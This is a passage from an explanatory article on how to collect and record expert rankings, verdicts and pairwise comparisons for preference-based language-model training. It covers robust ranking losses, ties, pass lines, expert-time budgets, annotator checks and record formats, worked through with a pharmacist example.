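The worst-case ranking is the reverse of the order in which the policy currently scores the responses, and the team sets ρ higher the less it trusts its labels. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and ρ at 0.1, the recorded order A, B, C has a loss of 0.72, the reverse order has a loss of 3.72, and the robust loss is 1.02. If training pushed the scores to 20, 10 and 0, the loss for the recorded order would fall almost to zero, but the robust loss would rise to 3. The worst-case term therefore keeps the policy from becoming too confident in any one ranking. Wu and colleagues report that the robust loss made little difference with clean labels but helped with corrupted ones, especially when the errors were at the top of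 the ranking.

Another remedy is to let experts leave responses unordered. OpenAI told its contractors that ties were welcome when two responses seemed similar in quality, and Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs before training. A team using the Plackett-Luce model can instead add the probabilities of both possible orders. If the pharmacist puts A first and cannot separate B from C, the two orders have probabilities of 0.486 and 0.179. Their sum, 0.665, is the probability that A comes first, so the model learns only that the pharmacist ranked A first.

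Unlike recording a tie as half a vote for each response, leaving the order of B and C open does not train the model to give them equal scores. Half votes are suitable when the expert considers the responses equally good, and an open order when they have different faults that she cannot weigh against each other. Blume and colleagues give the example of two captions for an empty table, one describing a bowl of fruit on it and the other a pitcher of water. Both captions are wrong, and forcing an order on them would only add noise.

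Yamashita and colleagues tested the effect of forcing such an order. Their small policy had to write a program that replaces certain numbers with words, and 60 automatic tests checked each attempt. One version of their method ranked a program above another only if it passed every test the other passed and at least one more. It reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after roughly 100,000 attempts, in all five runs on each of three targets. A second version, which ranked programs by the number of tests passed, needed more attempts on two targets and failed in two of the five runs on the third. The forced comparisons caused the difference, since the rest of the training was the same. However, the task was very simple and used program tests instead of human judgment.

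Some evidence suggests that the same problem occurs in language-model training. When Zhao, Wang and Yin made OPO's smooth approximation follow the true measure more closely, the trained model got worse. They suggest that several responses were good and had similar labels, so separating them sharply made some good responses less probable.

### Drawing a pass line through the ranking

An expert can supply the missing standard by marking where in the ranking the responses stop being acceptable. The pharmacist's record becomes A, B | C, D. The line can go in five places, including above A and below D, so the record now has 120 possible values and carries up to 6.9 bits. She doesn't need to give four verdicts, because if she passes B and fails C, the verdicts on A and D follow. With nine ranked responses, she would need at most four verdicts to place the line.

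This shortcut works only if she never ranks a failing response above a passing one. OpenAI's contractors could easily have done so, because the instructions for the training data put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. A contractor could rank a helpful but inaccurate answer first, above accurate ones, and then no line through the ranking would separate the accurate answers from the inaccurate ones. To avoid this, the pharmacist could sort the responses into passes and failures first, then rank within each group.

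OpenAI's form came close to this, because contractors rated each response and answered yes-or-no questions about it before they ranked the set. A team could use those answers to set a pass line.

With the line, the record also supplies labels for KTO and passed responses for ordinary fine-tuning. DPO can use every pair except C over D. For that pair, a loss such as APO-down would use the order without making C more probable. Ordering the responses can be valuable when none of them passes. In the program-writing task, a version that only separated fully correct programs from the rest never reached the 90% mark in 512,000 attempts, because it had no comparison to learn from until a correct program appeared.

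A reward model could also learn from the line directly. The team would add the line to the ranking as a fifth item, fix its score at 0 for every prompt, and train with the Plackett-Luce loss. This would fix the level of the scores and make 0 the pass mark, because adding 10 to the scores of the four responses would put C and D above the line and contradict the pharmacist's verdicts. The approach would not work in ranked DPO, because the line is not a response and has no log ratio, so Z(x) would no longer cancel. It follows from the formula, but the experiments described here did not test it.

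### Will rankings suit future methods?

One argument for collecting rankings is that a team can split a ranking into pairs later, but may not be able to build a ranking from separate pairs. If the pharmacist compares only A with B and C with D, six of the 24 possible orders remain. Three comparisons are enough if, for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats D. But nobody can know beforehand which three pairs will settle the order, and sorting four responses can take five comparisons.

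The argument holds if the alternative is a few scattered pairs, but not if it is comparing every pair. The six comparisons among four responses can come out in 64 ways, and 40 of these contain a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking form does not allow circles, so it hides them along with any sign that the expert is inconsistent. This removes information that preference models and Nash learning could use, since both can represent circular preferences. A ranking also omits the strength of each preference, which Nvidia's best reward models used.

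Recent methods don't clearly favour rankings either. GRPO derives its comparisons from scores, and rubric-based methods assess each response on separate criteria. Yamashita and colleagues use an order, but derive it from pass-or-fail checks. If the pharmacist recorded separately whether each response gives the warning and whether it refers the person to a doctor, a team could later work out a partial order from her answers, but it could not recover those answers from her ranking. By the same argument, verdicts on separate criteria keep more options open than a ranking does, at least for qualities an expert can write down as criteria.

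For qualities that are harder to define, such as clarity, a ranking with a pass line is a reasonable record to keep. The file should include the original order, the ties and the pass line so that a script can later produce pairs or single labels from them.

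## Planning a collection with limited expert time

A team planning a collection should first decide what the labels are for and which training method will use them. It should then write the standard, choose the responses, run a small pilot and settle the format. It should spend most of its experts' hours only after these steps, with checks along the way.

### The decision and the standard

Suppose a team wants to use DPO to make its model answer questions about drug interactions more safely. Before patients use the model, the team also wants to know how often its answers are safe. Pharmacists must therefore compare pairs of answers for DPO and judge whether individual answers are safe for the release decision. If the team only had to decide whether to release the model, the comparisons would waste the pharmacists' time.

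A written standard often looks clear until an expert applies it to borderline cases. The pharmacist's standard requires a warning about ibuprofen and blood pressure, but one response might say only that ibuprofen "may not suit everyone". Another might recommend seeing a doctor only if symptoms appear. Two or three experts should judge about ten such responses separately and then explain why their judgments differ. The team should add each response and the decision on it to the standard as an example.

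Bologna and colleagues gave their physicians a codebook of definitions, criteria and examples that they could consult throughout the work. In two pilots, physicians who disagreed strongly with the others had to explain why. After every batch of answers, the physicians rated how easy the instructions were to follow. If a later case forces a change in the standard, the team should number the new version and have experts judge the affected responses again.

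### Choosing responses worth comparing

For DPO, the responses should come from the model the team will train, but two answers from one model may be almost equally good. In Sun and colleagues' mathematical model, the share of correct labels depends on how well the assessor can tell responses apart and how much the responses vary in quality. If assessors label 67.5% of pairs correctly, doubling either quantity raises the share to 77.8%. Varying the responses, for example by sampling with more randomness, is usually easier than finding an expert who is twice as discerning.

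Limited evidence from human judges also suggests that agreement is higher when the two items are further apart. In *SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026), two people with experience of mathematical olympiads judged which of two problems was more relevant to a third. They agreed on 75.0% of the 20 cases that both judged, and on 85.7% of those where the two problems were furthest apart in the final ranking, though the second figure must come from only a handful of cases. An AI judge agreed with people on 78.0% of all 200 human judgments, and on 86.3% of those where the problems were furthest apart.

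A language model can cheaply screen pairs before experts judge them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used one to examine 100 pairs of chatbot responses per participant and keep the 15 with the most substantial differences. But the screening model may overlook errors that a team hires pharmacists to find, such as a wrong dose. Screened responses also don't represent the usual output of the model being evaluated, so their pass rate is a poor estimate of that model's overall pass rate. The team should set aside a random, unscreened sample to estimate the overall rate. With 100 verdicts, a true pass rate of 70% could easily appear as anything from 61% to 79%.

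Close pairs are more useful for ordering a long list. Georgiev and colleagues used their AI judge to order 150 candidates by repeatedly pairing those with similar numbers of wins. This took 1,500 comparisons instead of the 11,175 needed to compare every pair, and the resulting order agreed with people 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for random pairing. Each candidate took part in 20 comparisons, so occasional errors could average out, which they can't do when one expert judges each pair once.

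### What 100 hours buy

The illustrative figures below assume that an expert takes 4 minutes to read a response, 30 seconds to give a verdict, 1 minute to compare two responses she has read and 4 minutes to sort four. The physicians in the clinical study needed about 4 minutes even for short answers, so the assumed reading time may be too short for long ones. The last two columns assume that reading takes only 30 seconds.

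| Task | Minutes each | Number in 100 hours | Minutes each, short responses | Number in 100 hours, short responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on one response | 4.5 | 1,333 | 1 | 6,000 |
| Comparison of two | 9 | 667 | 2 | 3,000 |
| Comparison plus a verdict on each | 10 | 600 | 3 | 2,000 |
| Ranking of four | 20 | 300 | 6 | 1,000 |

When responses are long, experts spend 8 of the 9 minutes in a comparison reading. Adding two verdicts takes only one more minute, so the team collects 67 fewer comparisons but gains 1,200 verdicts. When responses are short, adding the verdicts reduces the number of comparisons by a third.

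By the earlier estimate, a ranking of four responses, split into pairs, is worth about 3.6 separate comparisons, so the 300 rankings are worth about 1,080. Experts could make only 667 separate comparisons in the same hours. Rankings yield more as long as each takes less than about 32 minutes, which allows for some rereading. Adding a pass line takes at most three verdicts per ranking, which reduces the number of rankings to 279.

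When responses are short, 1,000 rankings are equivalent to about 3,600 comparisons, while experts could make 3,000 comparisons directly in the same time. But the rankings cover only a third as many prompts. If reading a response takes less than about 7 seconds, rankings have no advantage over direct comparisons.

For long answers, rankings with a pass line are therefore the best option, followed by pairs with verdicts and then plain comparisons. If experts struggle to keep four long answers in mind, pairs with verdicts are safer, and they cover twice as many prompts. For short answers, a team that needs only DPO pairs will probably do best with plain comparisons on as many prompts as possible. A single verdict takes half as much expert time as a comparison for both long and short answers, so its value depends on the training method rather than on answer length.

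The pilot and the checks use some of the same 100 hours. Suppose the pilot takes 12 hours, a second expert judges 10% of the pairs, and the original experts judge 5% a second time. The team then gets verdicts on about 459 different pairs instead of 600.

### A pilot in two formats

With twelve hours of expert time, four experts can work three hours each. Each can judge eight pairs of responses in both formats, which takes 16 verdicts and eight comparisons, and then repeat four of the verdicts and two of the comparisons. Two experts should start with verdicts and two with comparisons, because having already read the responses may help them with the second format.

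A pilot of this size gives a fair estimate of the time per judgment and should expose an unclear standard, but it can't detect small differences in reliability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Even with 75 repeats, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Bologna and colleagues had each physician reassess six answers in each of two formats, which was too few to show whether judgments were more consistent in one format.

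The team should choose the format based on what the labels are for, unless the pilot reveals a serious problem, such as experts taking twice as long as planned. Once the team finalizes the form, it should keep the pilot's judgments only if the form and the standard haven't changed since the pilot.

### What the expert sees

Experts should rate each response before comparing responses. Nvidia's annotators rated both responses before comparing them. Zhao and colleagues had their art experts finish all the ratings first so that the comparisons could not influence the scores. Neither team reports trying the reverse order, so the support for this order is indirect. It comes mainly from Bansal and colleagues' finding that people rate responses differently when they see two at once.

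The form can show the two responses one at a time, record a verdict on each, and then show them together for comparison. But an expert may then prefer a response merely because she has just passed it. This does little harm when the expert is comparing safety, since a safe response should beat an unsafe one. If the team also wants to know which response is clearer, it should ask that separately.

The software should randomize which response the expert reads first and which side of the screen each appears on. In the Nvidia dataset described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They could not tell whether the later response made a stronger impression or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses, an explanation that random placement would have ruled out.

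The evidence on ties is mixed. Nvidia's form did not allow them, yet 22% of the pairs had no winner after averaging. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when people repeated a comparison, they preferred the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". This gap suggests that a forced slight preference is a weak label, but there were so few repeats that it could be due to chance.

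But some people may use ties too readily. The art experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with their group.

A team should probably allow ties, with separate options for "equally good" and "different faults that I can't weigh against each other", so that training can treat the two cases differently. People can use two tie options consistently. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels, two of them ties, and all three gave the same label to 70 of 100 items.

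A form that asks only for comparisons also needs a "neither is acceptable" option. If the expert has already marked each response as acceptable or not, marking both unacceptable records the same information, and she can still say which is worse.

The art experts could reopen their reference paintings in a side panel at any time while rating. Experts rating text could have a similar panel showing the standard and its borderline examples.

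### How many experts, and which ones

One expert per response is usually enough for training data. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examined datasets in which several people had labeled the same dialogue, mostly for emotion. A second label improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget over more items did better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14.

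Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. If one expert judges each of 600 pairs, the team gets about 480 correct labels and 120 wrong ones. If three experts judge each of 200 pairs and the majority decides, it gets about 179 correct labels and 21 wrong ones. The larger set is probably better for training as long as the errors are scattered. If all the experts share a mistaken belief, neither approach would correct it.

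A test set for comparing models needs more judgments per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examines how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the study found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few for reproducible comparisons. One reason, given in Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, is that two items can have the same majority label even though raters were nearly unanimous on one and almost evenly split on the other.

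The required number of raters rises further when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), this raised the best number from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. These studies mostly concern judgments such as whether a text is toxic or offensive, where disagreement is part of what the test should measure. Verdicts against a narrow professional standard should need fewer experts. Three experts per response is a reasonable start for a test set, with more where those three often disagree.

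Credentials alone don't show that someone will judge well. Bologna and colleagues chose freelance physicians by their credentials and recent work, then tested them in the two pilots. The researchers acknowledge that some credentials could still have been outdated or false.

A test with known answers also checks candidates directly. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) required people who judged generated images to get at least 16 of 20 pairs right, using a set that professional artists had labeled. A test this short lets some weak candidates through, since a person who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance of passing. The artists reached only 80% agreement, so some of the "right" answers were matters of taste. A test for pharmacists can avoid this problem by using clear factual errors.

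Questions should also match the expert's specialty. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) assigned questions in three ways: at random, by each expert's field, and by having experts write five questions on topics they knew intimately. Experts can judge answers to their own questions with confidence, but these questions may be harder than those ordinary users ask. With any of these methods, a skip button is a simple safeguard against experts judging answers outside their knowledge.

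### Signs of trouble

The team should check the judgments every week or so, while it can still correct the form or talk to the experts.

| Sign | Possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything passes | The standard is loose, the prompts are easy, or experts have stopped checking | Plant errors. If experts catch them, use harder prompts or rely more on comparisons |
| Experts' pass rates diverge | They differ in strictness, or judge different material | Have them judge the same responses, then clarify the standard |
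| Many ties | The responses are too alike, or an expert avoids choosing | Count ties by expert, and choose more varied responses if everyone has many |
| One screen position wins too often | Experts have a habit, or the placement isn't random | Check the software, then show some pairs again in reverse order |
| Circular preferences | Experts make slips, or weigh different qualities in different pairs | Read their reasons, and ask about each quality separately |
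| Repeated items get different judgments | The responses are close, the expert is tired, or the standard has shifted | Check whether the changes involve slight preferences, late hours or a new version of the standard |

Small differences may be due to chance. With 600 comparisons and random placement, one side will rarely win more than 54% by chance. If two experts each judge 150 randomly assigned responses and typically pass 70%, their pass rates should differ by more than 11 points only about one time in 20. Without random assignment, a larger gap may only mean that one expert got harder questions. Among the art experts, the share of comparisons won by painting A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%, which would be a reason to check the placement.

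Circular preferences can't appear if experts compare only one pair per prompt, so the team should include some prompts with three responses and ask for all three comparisons. An expert who chose at random would produce a circle one time in four. For the art experts, the rate was between 0.10% and 4.47%.

The art experts also each judged 30 pairs a second time, with at least ten other pairs in between, and gave the same answer 78.3% to 93.3% of the time. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so 68.0% of the time, but they were not experts, judged different material and waited three days, so neither figure is a target for pharmacists. An expert's own consistency still shows how much agreement to expect between experts, since two people can hardly agree with each other much more often than each repeats her own answers.

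The team should write its rules for discarding judgments before it sees the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or abnormal behaviour. The team should review experts who disagree with their colleagues rather than remove them. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the experts who differed most from their group and kept them all.

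### A record that keeps later choices open

The file should store what the expert did, not just the pairs or labels used in the first training run. The table shows a possible record for the four ibuprofen responses.

| Field | Example | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and standard | The ibuprofen question, version 2 of the standard | Finding judgments that a change in the standard affects |
| All responses and their source | A to D, with the model version and settings | Rebuilding pairs, and checking whether one model wrote most of the winners |
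| Order shown | C first, then A, D and B | Measuring position effects |
| Verdicts | A and B pass, C and D fail | KTO, pass rates and the pass line |
| Order and ties | A, B, C, D, with no ties | DPO pairs or whole rankings |
| Strength | A slightly over B, C much over D | Weighting or filtering pairs |
| Reasons | C lacks the warning, D gives false reassurance | Revising the standard and writing rubrics |
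| Expert | Code 07, hospital pharmacist | Comparing strictness and consistency |
| Time | Date, minutes reading each response, seconds choosing | Costs, fatigue and possibly strength of preference |
| Repeat | No | Keeping repeats out of the training data |

A code is enough to identify the expert who made each judgment, and it lets the team publish the judgments without names. Without some identifier, nobody could later account for each expert's habits.

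The time an annotator takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is, because people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses these times to train a reward model. Because some people are slower than others, it compares times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those from one annotator. It ranks the judgments in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps in score. In simulations, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data.

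The response times in those simulations were artificial, and an expert may take longer because an answer is long or she has to look up a dose. The form should therefore record the time spent reading each response separately from the time spent making the final choice.
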